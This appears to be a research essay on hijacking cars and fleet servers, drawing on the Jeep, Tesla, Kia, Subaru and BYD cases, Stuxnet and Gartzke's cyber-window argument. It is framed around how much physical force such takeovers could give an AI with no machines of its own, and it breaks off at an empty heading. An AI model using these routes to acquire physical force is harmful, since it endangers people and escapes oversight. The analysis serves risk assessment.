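# Hijacking vehicles, drones and robots: what takeovers have achieved and how much physical force they could give an AI

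## What counts as hijacking a machine, and why a cyberattack might need physical force

Hijacking a machine means making it act on commands or false information from someone other than its rightful operator. Cars, ships, drones, aircraft and robots can all be hijacked in principle, because computers now control their steering, brakes and motors, and many of those computers take instructions over a radio or a network. Researchers have hijacked some of these machines in demonstrations. In other cases, a government or a lone hacker has claimed a takeover that outsiders could not verify.

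Hijacking matters for road and air safety, and also for what cyberattackers could achieve. Hackers can black out a city or cut off its telephones, but engineers usually restore the system within hours or weeks, so an attacker who wants to exploit the outage has to act before then. A state can send soldiers, but a criminal gang or an AI with no machines of its own would need another source of physical force. One possible source is other people's machines.

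### The cyber window

In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that American officials warning of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" listed harms without asking what an attacker would gain from them. In his account, force serves political ends in two ways. It can punish an opponent, who then changes course for fear of more, or it can conquer, by seizing and holding people and territory. Cyberattacks do both poorly. A threat to switch off a country's radio networks convinces nobody without proof, and the proof shows the target which vulnerability to fix. Conquest requires someone physically present.

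Gartzke illustrates this by imagining that the Japanese aircraft at Pearl Harbor in 1941 had carried "delay bombs", which disable a ship for only hours, days or possibly weeks. Japan would have started a total war while leaving the American fleet intact. The raid would have made sense only as cover for an invasion of the US mainland, which Japan never seriously planned. He thinks most cyberattacks work like delay bombs. In the Belfer Center's *Making Sense of Cyberwar* (2014), a short version of the same argument, he imagines an attack that knocks out a country's communications or transport and asks, "What then?" Once power and vehicles are working again, the target looks for a way to retaliate.

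The cyber window is the limited time during which a cyberattack keeps a defender's systems from working. Follow-on force is physical action taken during that window to turn a temporary disruption into a lasting gain. Gartzke compares cyberattacks to the artillery barrages of the First World War, which cleared enemy trenches but led to a breakout only if infantry followed. He concludes, against the common view, that cyberattacks should mostly help countries that are already strong, because those countries have the military forces to follow up.

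His clearest example is Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008, when cyberattacks accompanied a ground war. A newer case is the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. *Noen skrudde av lyset* (Fadnes, 2026), a report from Caracas for a Norwegian newspaper, describes fighter jets, drones and helicopters coming in over a blacked-out city. *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro* (Matishak, 2026) quotes the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, who credited the agency's cyber operations with the intelligence that located Maduro and said that special forces had him within four minutes of landing. Ellis was praising his own agency, and locating a man is different from disabling a country. Whatever caused the blackout, seizing Maduro still required troops on the ground.

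Even an army may not use the opening a cyberattack creates. In *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), Nadiya Kostyuk and Gartzke judged that Russian cyber operations had neither replaced conventional combat nor added much to it, although Russian hackers had been inside Ukrainian networks for years. Hackers cut satellite communications for thousands of people as the invasion began, but Kostyuk and Gartzke note in Defense One (2022) that most of Ukraine kept its internet and mobile phones. Kostyuk's earlier paper with Yuri Zhukov, *Invisible Digital Front* (2017), reports that hackers on both sides in Ukraine had trouble even responding to events on the battlefield, and that the timing of cyber actions in Syria bore no relation to the fighting. It seems hard, even for an army, to create an opening and use it in time. *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian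 War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers one reason, which is that commanders will prefer the certainty of a precision strike to the uncertain effect of a cyberattack.

In *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes*, Richard Harknett and Max Smeets ask whether Gartzke's thesis might be "both correct and misplaced". They agree that cyberattacks are a poor means of coercion, but argue that states can also gain on their rivals without coercion or war. They want scholars to study campaigns, which are series of coordinated operations whose effects add up over time. Their main example is Chinese espionage. In 2014 Chinese hackers took almost 22 million records of current and former US government employees, including fingerprint data for 5.6 million of them. China could combine these with stolen medical, travel and hotel records to track American personnel. Stolen data on the F-35 fighter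 helped Chinese designers make their own aircraft harder to detect on radar from the front. The theft also forced Lockheed Martin, the F-35's maker, to rewrite software and redesign antennas. Sceptics answer that China has had trouble turning stolen data into working technology. Harknett and Smeets concede that China gained relatively little from the F-35 theft for the amount of data stolen, but they argue for judging the results over a longer period.

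I think they are right about theft, or at least right enough to narrow Gartzke's claim.

An attacker can keep a stolen design after the owner fixes the vulnerability, but the effects of a disruptive attack are temporary. Power returns after a blackout, and an attacker can't accumulate blackouts as they can stolen designs. This still leaves open who would act while the disruption lasts.

Gartzke makes one exception, for cyberattacks that do lasting harm. The usual example is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, which sent wrong speeds to the motors of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran until the centrifuges broke. In *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), Lucas Kello counts the hundreds of wrecked centrifuges as a sign that the harm from cyberattacks is growing. Jon Lindsay replies that the worm depended on secrecy, so its designers limited the damage to a loss of efficiency. Either way,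 the worm did lasting damage because it reached moving machinery. According to the survey *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), the effects of actuators (the parts that turn a command into movement, such as a motor, brake or steering drive) are irreversible.

### The control loop

Nearly every machine that steers itself or is steered remotely runs on the same cycle. In a delivery drone, for example, sensors (a satellite-navigation receiver, a gyroscope, perhaps a camera) measure position and tilt. An onboard computer combines the measurements into an estimate, compares it with where the drone should be, and sends corrections to the motors. The drone moves, and the cycle repeats many times a second. An operator controls the machine through the command link, a radio or network connection. Commercial products commonly also connect to a fleet server, a company computer that can send commands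 or software to many machines at once.

*Deriving Cyber-security Requirements for Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) lists the conditions such a loop needs to work. The sensor data must reach the computer unaltered, the computer must estimate and calculate correctly, its signal must reach the actuators unaltered, and the actuators must respond as they should. Each round must also finish within a time limit set by the machine's physics. An attacker can break the loop by making one of these conditions fail, but using the machine for a different goal requires keeping nearly all of them intact. This is why crashing a drone is so much easier than flying it to an address.

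Cardenas (2021), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, a chapter of a British reference work, identifies eight points at which someone can attack a loop of this kind. One of these attacks is physical destruction. The other seven interfere with the commands, the sensor data or the server that manages the machine.

Interfering with commands means forging, altering or blocking orders on their way to the actuators. An attacker can do this over the command link or inside the machine, through the in-vehicle network that carries messages between a vehicle's small computers. Cardenas's oldest case is an attack on a sewage system in Queensland, Australia, in 2000. A contractor who wanted a permanent job there impersonated a pumping station by radio and, over three months, released more than 750,000 gallons of untreated sewage into parks, rivers and hotel grounds.

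False sensor data works differently because every command in the control loop can be genuine. A heating controller that receives a falsely low temperature reading will add heat, with all its parts working as designed. The 2019 paper calls this a very pernicious form of attack because the controller gets information about the world only through its sensors. The best-known version for vehicles is GPS spoofing, in which someone sends false satellite-navigation signals so that a receiver computes the wrong position or time.

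Attackers have reason to target the managing server because it controls many machines. In December 2015, attackers cut power in parts of Ukraine using computers in the distribution companies' control rooms, which already had authority over the equipment. A carmaker's or robot maker's fleet server has similar control over its products. Attackers can also combine these routes. Stuxnet changed both the commands to the centrifuges and the readings that came back, so the operators saw nothing wrong.

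### Four degrees of control

Plenty of attacks on companies that make or run machines are not hijackings at all. The survey *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2017), which shares its title with Cardenas's chapter, classes an attack that never reaches a sensor or actuator as purely cyber. Stealing a carmaker's customer files belongs there. Where an attack does reach the machine, the control it gives comes in four degrees, in rising order:

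- stopping the machine, so that it halts or never starts;
- disturbing it, so that it moves or works wrongly, without the attacker choosing the result;
- steering it where the attacker wants;
- tasking it, which means having it complete useful work.

These degrees describe what happens to the machine, but whether it counts as hijacked depends on how that happens. If a car will not start because an attacker has sent it an instruction to stay off, this is a hijacking of the lowest degree, since the car has acted on a stranger's command. If it will not start because malicious software has wrecked its computer, the better word is sabotage. The attacker cannot drive the car in either case, though a dead car in the wrong place can still block a road.

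An attacker can bring a drone down early by jamming it or by forging an order to land, but only the forged order counts as hijacking. Jamming means drowning a radio signal in noise so that the receiver loses it. Many drones have a built-in rule for a lost command link, such as landing on the spot, so a jammed drone that lands under this rule is still following its owner's instructions. If an attacker who forges the order can also choose where the drone lands, the degree of hijacking rises to steering, and the attacker may be able to take the drone.

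A ship is hijacked if an attacker uses false satellite signals to steer it where they choose, even if the crew is competent and the rudder works. An attacker who can push it off course without knowing where it will end up has only disturbed it. Cardenas describes GPS attacks that bring drivers to a destination the attacker chose, which counts as hijacking. A loaded ship has so much momentum that even a small push off course could do permanent damage near rocks or a bridge, though probably only once.

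Tasking is by far the most demanding. For a hijacked robot to carry a box into the next room, something has to find the box, grip it, keep the robot upright and notice if the load slips. If the robot's own software can already do all this, a single false order may be enough. Otherwise, the hijacker has to direct each movement and needs a working view through the robot's sensors. More capable robots are therefore easier to put to work, both for their owners and for hijackers.

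Only steering and tasking give an attacker much usable force. Follow-on force has to achieve something at a chosen place before the window closes, and a steered vehicle can do that crudely by hitting something there at speed. Holding a building or repairing a generator takes many steps in order, so it needs tasking. Stopping and disturbing mostly widen the disruption from the cyberattack. They can cause permanent damage, as at Natanz, but there the damage was limited to the hijacked centrifuges, which the attackers could not move elsewhere.

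### Five questions for any takeover

The degree of control does not settle how much a takeover is worth. A hacker who steers one car for a minute has less force at hand than the word "steering" suggests, and a hacker who can stop a million cars may have more than "stopping" suggests. Five questions bring out the difference:

1. What degree of control did the hijacker have?
2. Over how many machines?
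3. For how long?
4. Doing what work?
5. How easily could the owner end it?

A hijacker may lose the use of a machine because the owner takes it back or because it reaches the end of its endurance, the time it can work before it needs energy, repair or human help. The question about work is whether the hijacker can make the machine complete a physical task, such as moving a box. A robot that waves its arms on a stranger's command demonstrates a security flaw, but does not show that the hijacker can make it do useful work.

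How easily the owner can end the takeover matters more for hijacked machines than for Gartzke's infantry, because soldiers who cross a border during a blackout are still there when the power returns. A hijacked machine works for the attacker only while the attacker's access lasts. That access comes from a cyberattack, and the owner will try to end it by patching the software, cutting the connection or pulling out the battery. The attacker can therefore lose the machine as quickly as the opportunity it was meant to exploit.

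## Taking over a car's steering, brakes and engine

The network inside a modern car connects dozens of computers that do jobs such as working the brakes, assisting the steering and locking the doors. *Adventures in Automotive Networks and Control Units* (Valasek and Miller, 2014) describes how messages travel on a CAN bus, the usual type of network. Every computer receives every message and uses a label to tell whether the message is relevant to it. Messages carry no proof of which computer sent them, so an attacker who controls one computer on the network can imitate the others.

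An attacker who breaks in by radio usually first gains control of the head unit or the telematics unit, the main parts of a car with outside connections. The head unit is the computer behind the central touchscreen, and the telematics unit is a built-in mobile phone that can call for help after a crash. Someone who takes over the head unit can change the music, track the car's position and perhaps listen to the passengers. To affect driving, they also need a way to send messages from that unit to the brakes, engine or steering, and those parts have to act on the messages.

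Many cars have a gateway, a chip or small computer that joins two parts of the network and controls which messages can cross. It protects the car only as long as its software is intact, and in the two best-known remote takeovers, of a Jeep and a Tesla, the attackers replaced that software with their own. In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car* (2019), Charlie Miller, who attacked the Jeep with Chris Valasek, blames the lack of code signing. This is a safeguard in which the maker attaches a cryptographic signature to its software and the chip refuses any update without a valid one. Miller thinks that if the Jeep's gateway had checked signatures, he and Valasek would probably have published a break-in to the head unit and stopped there.

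Cutting the head unit off completely would be safer still. But Tamás Pentz of the Hungarian firm PCA Cyber Security, quoted by McManus (2026) in *Hackers podem tomar o controle do seu carro com um ataque cibernético?*, points out that functions such as parking assistance need both the screen and the ability to control the car.

### First by cable, then by radio

Karl Koscher and colleagues, from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego, published the first well-known experiments in 2010, in *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*. They connected a computer to the internal network of an ordinary sedan and sent false messages that changed the speedometer display, stopped the engine, and applied or released individual brakes regardless of what the driver did. They did not name the model, but Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of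 an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, say it was believed to be a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu.

Critics replied that anyone who can plug a computer into a car can also cut its brake lines. The same group called this criticism justified in its next paper and set out to get in without touching the wiring. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, 2011) reported several ways into a mass-produced sedan. A doctored song on a CD took over the media player, although the same disc played normally on a home computer. Malicious software could spread through a repair shop's Wi-Fi to the tools that mechanics plug into cars, and from there to the cars themselves. The researchers also got in over Bluetooth, either through the driver's infected phone or with a laptop that stayed near the car long enough to pair with it unnoticed. Pairing took 13.5 hours,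 12.5 hours and 15 minutes in three trials. They could also phone the car's cellular modem from any distance and take over the telematics unit.

Each of these routes let an attacker reach every other computer in the car. Carmakers kept the radio and the brakes on separate networks, but the computers that bridged those networks would accept new software from an attacker. Industry experts told the group that the separation often had more to do with bandwidth and ease of assembly than with security, which the group had earlier assumed was the reason.

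The 2011 work showed that an attacker could take complete control of the car's computers without a cable, but this still did not include control of the steering. Checkoway and colleagues list steering and the parking brake among the last functions that computers did not generally control. An attacker could stop this car or interfere with it dangerously, but could not choose where it went. The researchers also considered what someone might gain from such access, and fully demonstrated two uses, theft and surveillance.

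Automatic parking removed that limit, because self-parking cars, like those with lane-keeping systems, need a steering motor that responds to messages from the network. With a grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency, Miller and Valasek bought a 2010 Ford Escape and a 2010 Toyota Prius, both with parking assistance. In 2013 they reported that, through a cable, they could control steering, braking, acceleration and the displays "in some circumstances". They wanted others to join in, so they also published their tools and the exact messages, which the university researchers had withheld.

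The industry again responded that the attackers had needed a wired connection. Toyota said that it, like all carmakers, focused on stopping wireless attacks from outside the vehicle, and called its systems "robust and secure". By the end of 2013, one group had entered a car remotely without being able to steer it, and another had turned the steering wheels of two cars it was wired into, but nobody had shown remote entry and control of the steering in the same vehicle.

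### The Jeep

Miller and Valasek spent 2014 comparing the designs of many cars, and chose the 2014 Jeep Cherokee as their target because it had many wireless connections, a simple internal network and plenty of driver aids, and they could afford one. They call the resulting paper the culmination of three years of research.

They first got into the head unit over the Jeep's own Wi-Fi, a paid service that most owners probably didn't have and that reached about 32 metres. They then tried the mobile network. They assumed that the carrier, Sprint, would block one customer's device from contacting another's, so they bought miniature cell towers to get around the block. Sprint turned out not to block these connections, even between cities, so Valasek, in Pittsburgh, could reach the Jeep in St Louis. An attacker needed a device on Sprint's network and a Jeep that was switched on, and the driver did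 not have to do anything.

This gave them control of the head unit, but its main processor could not send messages to the brakes or steering. The messages had to go through a second chip, which did not check where its software came from. They rewrote that software remotely and could then send whatever messages they liked.

In July 2015 *Wired* published an account of a test drive in which one of its journalists drove a Jeep while researchers hacked it. The researchers cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch.

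The attacks in the paper were more limited than that drive suggests, because many of them worked only at low speed. A car's computers constantly exchange normal messages, but they can also receive diagnostic messages from mechanics' equipment. Diagnostic messages are more powerful, since a mechanic may need to switch off a fuel injector or bleed the brakes, so most of the computers ignore them above about 5 to 10 miles per hour. The paper's methods for killing the engine and disabling the brakes relied on diagnostic messages, so they had this limit.

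Steering for parking and braking to avoid a collision use normal messages, which have no such general limit, but the Jeep had a different defence. When the researchers sent a false order to brake, the car's own collision-prevention computer kept sending messages that no braking was needed. In the Prius, false messages could override genuine ones in this kind of conflict, but the Jeep's brake computer detected the contradiction and switched collision prevention off. The Jeep's parking system reacted in much the same way, although the wheel moved slightly, mostly when the car was standing still.

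Valasek and Miller got around this by first silencing the genuine computer, so that only their own messages remained. That step needed diagnostic messages, so the attack again worked only at low speed. They say they put little effort into this part because their subject was remote access, so a more patient attacker might have done more.

The 2015 attack could disrupt the Jeep in road traffic badly enough to kill someone. At parking speeds, it could also turn the steering wheel as the attacker chose. This is steering in a narrow sense, but the published work does not show anyone driving the Jeep to a chosen place, which would also require control of its speed and some view of the road. Miller recalls that the researchers had to have the car towed out of a ditch after one remote turn of the wheel. He also writes that they controlled steering and braking "at speed", but the 2015 paper does not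 support this for steering. He may have been thinking of their later work, in which they connected to the car by cable.

### How many vehicles, and for how long

Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million cars in the Jeep case, and reports often treat that figure as the number that could be hacked. Miller and Valasek took control of a Jeep they owned, then searched Sprint's network for others. In one session, they found 2,695 vehicles whose head units responded in the same way. These vehicles seemed vulnerable, but Miller and Valasek did not break into them to confirm it.

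To estimate the total number of vulnerable vehicles, Miller and Valasek borrowed a method that biologists use to count wild animals. The fewer tagged animals that reappear in a second catch, the larger the estimated population. Their search had found only 21 duplicates, which gave an estimate of about 382,000 vehicles, with a range of 292,000 to 471,000. After the recall, they remarked that this seemed a bit low. It may have been, but the recall covered cars with the flawed equipment whether or not they were switched on and within reach of a mobile signal. Miller later wrote that they could have compromised any one of 1.4 million vehicles. That is plausible for the head unit, which they entered through the same exposed service, but nobody tested the rest of the attack on every recalled model.

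The attack could have spread from car to car, with each hijacked car finding and infecting other vulnerable cars without any driver noticing. Valasek and Miller raise this possibility in their paper and beg readers not to try it. The low-speed limits would still have applied in each Jeep, but stopping or disturbing thousands of cars on the same morning would be a much larger event than crashing one.

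The route closed quickly once it was public. Fiat Chrysler released a patch on 16 July 2015, *Wired* published its story on 21 July, and the recall came on 24 July. Sprint also blocked the connection, on 23 July according to a Fiat Chrysler statement quoted in eWeek's *Fiat Chrysler Recalling 1.4 Million Autos Over Remote Hacking Fears*, or on 24 July according to the researchers. The block mattered most in the short run, because it protected every car at once without owners or dealers having to do anything. Dark Reading's *Jeep Hack 0Day* quotes Valasek as saying that the attack could no longer be used. According to his own paper, however, someone nearby could still reach an unpatched car through its Wi-Fi or a miniature cell tower.

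Within days of publication, a phone company cut off the access that had taken the researchers years to build. Miller and Valasek had already told Fiat Chrysler about the exposed service in October 2014, and in May 2015 that it was open to the mobile network. An attacker who told nobody could have kept the access for longer, at least until they used it widely enough to draw attention. Miller said the Jeep never reported a problem to Chrysler, even though he and Valasek attacked it hundreds of times and reprogrammed its computers tens of times.

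### Higher speeds, and Tesla

In 2016 Miller and Valasek went back to the Jeep, this time with a laptop wired to its internal network. *CAN Message Injection* describes how they got past the low-speed limits by using a different method to disable the computers that sent genuine messages. They could now turn the wheel sharply at driving speed and interfere with acceleration and braking. Fiat Chrysler replied that the two researchers had found no new remote way in, and that their method required physical access to the car.

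An attacker who needs a cable inside the car can do little more than someone with a pair of pliers, as critics had said in 2010. But the 2016 work showed that the previous year's restriction to low speeds came from the particular method used. If someone had combined the 2016 method with a working remote entry, a stranger could have turned the wheel on a motorway. Even so, a violent turn at speed counts as a disturbance in this report's terms, because the attacker chooses when the car leaves the road but controls very little of what happens next.

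The closest parallel to the Jeep takeover was an attack on a Tesla Model S by Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent. In September 2016 the group took over the car through its Wi-Fi connection and web browser. Its researchers applied the brakes from 12 miles away while the car was moving. They could also open the boot and fold in a mirror, but they did not steer. As in the Jeep, a gateway separated the touchscreen computer from the driving systems, and the attackers could rewrite the gateway's software because it did not check new code before accepting it. Tesla sent out a fix over the air within about ten days and, Miller reports, added code signing to the gateway.

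In 2017 Keen found a way around the signature check, which had made the attack harder, and again operated the brakes, doors and lights of a Tesla remotely. Tesla patched this flaw too. In 2019 Keen published a test in which it steered a Model S with a wireless games controller, which was more complete control than anything in the 2015 Jeep paper. Tesla replied that its 2017 and 2018 updates had already fixed the main vulnerability behind the test.

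Miller hoped that his and Valasek's publications would prompt many similar studies, but in 2019 he was disappointed that he could name only Keen as having done comparable work. Breaking into one computer in a car had become common, but extending the attack to the brakes took months for each model and required a car that the researchers could risk damaging.

### Newer cars

In April 2025 PCAutomotive, the Hungarian firm now called PCA Cyber Security, showed how it had entered a 2020 Nissan Leaf's head unit over Bluetooth and then kept control of it through the mobile network. The researchers could track the car and record conversations in it. They could also operate the doors, windows, mirrors, lights, wipers and horn, and turn the steering wheel, even while the car was moving. They did not report controlling the accelerator or the brakes. This goes beyond the disturbance Keen caused in its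 first Tesla attack, but a hijacker who can steer a car and can't control its speed depends on the driver to keep it moving, and the driver can brake.

Pentz, whose firm did this work, says in McManus that whether an attacker can get from the head unit to systems such as the steering depends on how well the maker has separated them. A 2026 demonstration in Australia supports this. For the TV programme *Four Corners*, the security firm Fortify Labs spent two weeks on a BYD Shark 6, a Chinese plug-in hybrid pickup. On screen, a hacker listened through the microphones, operated the locks and, at night, switched off the headlights while the truck was moving. Viewers could easily have concluded that the hacker did all of this over the internet.

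Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026) simulated the access that a manufacturer has to its own vehicles, so the researchers did not look for a remote way in. They installed their software by hand, and it worked remotely from then on. They controlled the headlights and wipers separately, through a small computer spliced into the truck's wiring. The divisions inside the head unit kept them out of the cameras, though they did not try to break through those divisions.

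BYD complained that the programme had left out these details. It added that a driver would have to accept an on-screen prompt before an app could use the microphone or location, according to Carscoops' *BYD Says 'Hacker' Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring As Aussie Documentary Slammed As Hit Piece* (2026). The company still promised an update to close the route into the head unit, which suggests that it took the finding seriously. Fortify Labs used the wired-in computer to interfere with the truck but did not steer it, though losing the headlights on a dark road is a serious hazard.

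Other results from 2026 concern only the first step, getting in. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports on a contest that pays researchers for previously unknown flaws in car equipment. The organisers awarded $1,047,000 for 76 flaws over three days in January, 37 of them on the first day. The targets included entertainment units and chargers for electric cars, and contestants win by taking over the device in front of them. The totals suggest that skilled people can get into a great deal of automotive equipment, but they give almost no indication of how many of those devices provide access to a car's brakes.

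A Bluetooth flaw reported in July lets an attacker unlock car doors. *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors* (DeGeurin, 2026) lists Honda, Toyota and Jeep models among those affected. The flaw could help a thief get into a car, but unlocking the doors doesn't give an attacker control over how the car moves. Like the Jeep recall figure, the 2 million counts cars at risk, not known break-ins.

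Newer in-car networks may not fix the weaknesses of older ones. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports seven previously unknown flaws in the next generation of standards for communication between a car's computers. Attackers might use these flaws to take control of driver-assistance functions. The study also found that the new core rules for sending messages and handling errors keep every known weakness of the old ones. Many of the weaknesses are now outside the car. *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (McRae, 2026) describes a University of Gothenburg study in which more than a third of the software vulnerabilities in connected cars came from external apps, websites and cloud services. An attacker who gets into a carmaker's servers may not need to defeat a gateway, because the car already accepts the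 carmaker's commands.

### Has anyone done this maliciously?

There is no documented case of a criminal or a state remotely taking over the driving of someone's car. Fiat Chrysler told regulators in 2015 that it knew of no incident apart from the one involving the researchers' own Jeep. In December 2026 Pentz told McManus that most of these vulnerabilities still appeared only in research and that there was no record of such attacks.

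Thieves attack in-vehicle networks at close range. Thieves stole security researcher Ian Tabor's car by reaching its electronics through the wiring behind a headlight. Once inside, they could drive it away themselves. Criminals have also interfered with parked cars remotely. After hackers attacked Delta, a Russian maker of car alarms, in January 2026, some owners could not use the company's app to unlock or start their cars.

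Malicious takeovers may have happened without being recorded. Miller says the Jeep attack left almost no forensic trace, so investigators might blame a single malicious crash on driver error. They would almost certainly notice hundreds of cars braking or swerving at once, so the lack of recorded cases is much stronger evidence that no attack on that scale has happened.

Pentz suggests that the lack of attacks may be because criminals don't have the technical means or because the returns are too low. If skill is the obstacle, it may not last, because AI can take over much of the slow work of reading a car's software that took Miller and Valasek years. McManus reports that AI is already making cars more vulnerable, and that 83% of automotive software developers in a 2026 survey thought vehicles would probably become significant targets within three years. If the obstacle is low returns, easier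 attacks would change less for ordinary thieves, who can't make money by making a car swerve. Low returns wouldn't deter an attacker whose goal was disruption.

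## Commanding many vehicles through company servers

An attacker who gets into a carmaker's fleet server can skip most of the work that went into the Jeep takeover, because the server is already connected to every car with a modem that the company has sold.

An owner typically sends a command from a phone app to the company's server, which checks that this person may control this car and then relays the command over the mobile network. The car generally checks only that the command came from the server. If the server wrongly accepts a stranger as the owner, the car will unlock even if its own defences are excellent.

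The commands an intruder can send depend on what the company chose to offer. Most connected cars can report their location, lock and unlock their doors, sound the horn and start the engine or the heating. Some car lenders and makers of farm machinery can also stop a vehicle from starting. Manufacturers send out new software in the same way, and taxi companies send destinations. Remote steering is almost never available, because few owners have any use for it. Tesla's Summon feature is a partial exception, since it lets an owner standing nearby call the car across a car park at low speed.

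Attacks that reached more vehicles gave less control over each one. Researchers who attacked a single car sometimes reached its steering, while those who got into a server could reach millions of cars but do little more than unlock, start or immobilise them. One reason is that the server has no steering command to send. Another is that steering requires a view of the road and constant corrections for each car, whereas an order not to start is the same for a million cars. Automation could monitor the road and make the corrections, but it would still need a steering command that the server lacks.

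### Kia and Subaru

In June 2024 Sam Curry and three other security researchers found that they could command a Kia if they knew its number plate. The flaw was in a website for Kia's dealers and affected cars made after 2013, according to *Hacking Kia cars made after 2013 using just their license plate* (Paganini, 2024). Curry reports in *Hacking Kia* that the attack took about 30 seconds per car and worked on any Kia with the right hardware, even if the owner had no active subscription to the connected service. Attackers could also add themselves to the car's account as a second user the owner could not see.

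Teague's *Researchers Gained Control of Some Kia Models Using License Plate Numbers* reports that the researchers could locate a car, work its locks and sound its horn, among other functions. InsideEVs' *Hackers Get Keys to Any Kia With Just A License Plate* adds that they could start the engine. Remote start is mainly for warming or cooling the cabin, and a driver normally still needs a key to drive away.

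The "millions" in BroBible's *Hackers Figured Out How To Control Millions Of Kia Cars* refers to cars that hackers could reach. At 30 seconds per car, someone working through a list of number plates one at a time would get through 2,880 cars in a day and need almost a year for a million. A program could send many requests at once, but a sudden increase in unlock commands would also give Kia a reason to investigate.

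That November, Curry and Shubham Shah found a more powerful flaw in a website for Subaru's staff. Curry's *Hacking Subaru* describes access to every vehicle and customer account on Subaru's connected service in the United States, Canada and Japan. With a surname and postcode, or a number plate, an attacker could start, stop, lock, unlock or locate a car. They could also see everywhere it had been in the past year, to within five metres. "Stop" here probably means switching off a remotely started engine, since Curry does not describe halting a car on the road.

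The researchers tested this on a friend's car, with permission. According to Curry's account, quoted in 9to5Mac, they added themselves as users, sent the unlock command and received a video of the car responding. The owner got no message about the new user.

*Subaru Starlink flaw allowed experts to remotely hack cars* (Paganini, 2025) says that Subaru fixed the flaw within 24 hours of Curry reporting it. Kia took about two months. A server flaw exposes every car at once, but repairing it also protects them all, as Sprint's block on the Jeep attack did. But companies seem to keep making the same kind of mistake. BroBible quotes a *Wired* report that the researchers had found similar web flaws affecting Honda, Hyundai, Toyota and other brands over two years.

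### Cars that will not start

In 2010 a former employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, immobilised more than 100 customers' cars. The dealership fitted cars with a small box that let it block the ignition or sound the horn if a buyer fell behind on payments. The box could not stop a car that was already running. The former employee used a colleague's login to send commands to the cars of people who had paid. Some of them missed work, and some had to disconnect the battery to silence the horn. The attack ended after about five days, when the dealership changed its passwords.

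He needed only a password to a system that could already disable the cars, not skill in hacking them. Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You* argues that such a mass shutdown is a more realistic danger than a stranger steering a car remotely. Preventing police cars or delivery vans from starting would do a great deal of harm.

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, examined this danger by testing two electric buses in a disused mine, where outside radio signals could not interfere. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was an older one from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and run diagnostics, and that this included access to the systems managing the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus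 or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive software over the air.

Ruter found no evidence that anyone could drive the Yutong bus remotely, and the onboard cameras had no internet connection. It also found no evidence that Yutong had misused its access, which the company said it used for maintenance. The test showed what Yutong could do with that access, and what an intruder on its servers might do. Ruter said an operator could disconnect the bus by removing its SIM card. This would block further commands, but also useful updates, and it would come too late if the bus had already received a harmful command.

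The clearest wartime demonstration of a remote lock followed a theft in Ukraine in 2022, when Russian soldiers took 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol. CNN reported that some of it travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found that they could not start the combine harvesters because of a remote lock. The dealership's staff could also track the machines by GPS. Unlike hijackers, the people who locked the harvesters were entitled to do so, but anyone who took over the same system could have locked the harvesters of farmers who had paid for them. A contact of the dealership told CNN that the thieves seemed to have found advisers to help them get around the lock, and that they could still sell the machines for parts.

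The 2026 demonstration on the BYD Shark 6 pickup also concerned a manufacturer's access, but it did not involve BYD's servers. Fortify Labs first removed BYD's SIM card and ran everything through its own connection, so it did not test how hard those servers are to break into. The researchers did not report reaching the steering or brakes, either from the touchscreen computer or through the truck's wiring. Fortify Labs names ransomware as an overlooked risk of such access. Criminals could use it to disable vehicles and demand payment to release them.

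In other cars, the touchscreen may be more closely connected to the driving functions. *Hacking infotainment systems in BYD and Lynk&Co cars* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a study of two other BYD models and a Lynk & Co in which researchers hacked only the entertainment system and then interfered with driver-assistance functions, which can include keeping a car in its lane and braking for obstacles. If a manufacturer's server can install software on that system, an attacker who took over the server could reach many cars and also have more control over each one.

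### Software updates

Software updates are the main exception to the trade-off, because an update can change how a car drives. In 2018 the magazine *Consumer Reports* found that a Tesla Model 3 took 152 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour. Tesla sent out new brake software within days, and the same car then stopped in 133 feet. A remote update could presumably also lengthen the braking distance of a whole fleet.

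Manufacturers guard against this in two main ways. The first is code signing, which the Jeep's gateway lacked. If the company keeps its signing keys off the server that delivers updates, an attacker who takes over only that server cannot produce software the cars will accept. The second is staging, in which the company sends an update to a small share of its cars and watches for problems before sending it to the rest.

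In November 2023, Rivian, an American maker of electric vehicles, sent out an update with the wrong security certificate, which left drivers with blank screens. Because Rivian was releasing the update in stages, it could stop after reaching about 3% of its vehicles. The affected vehicles could still drive, but some needed a repair that Rivian could not deliver over the air.

Neither safeguard is complete. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, hackers inserted malicious code into a company's network-management software before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers then installed an update with a valid signature. Releasing the update in stages would not have helped much either, because the code lay dormant for about two weeks. The same method could in principle work on cars, but an attacker would also need to understand the brake or steering software well enough to change it.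 Many cars also have separate computers that check each other's behaviour. No one is publicly known to have sent a malicious update to a fleet of road vehicles.

Even a successful malicious update would mostly stop cars or interfere with how they run. To send thousands of ordinary cars somewhere useful to the attacker, the attacker would have to supply software that can drive, which self-driving cars already have.

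### False destinations

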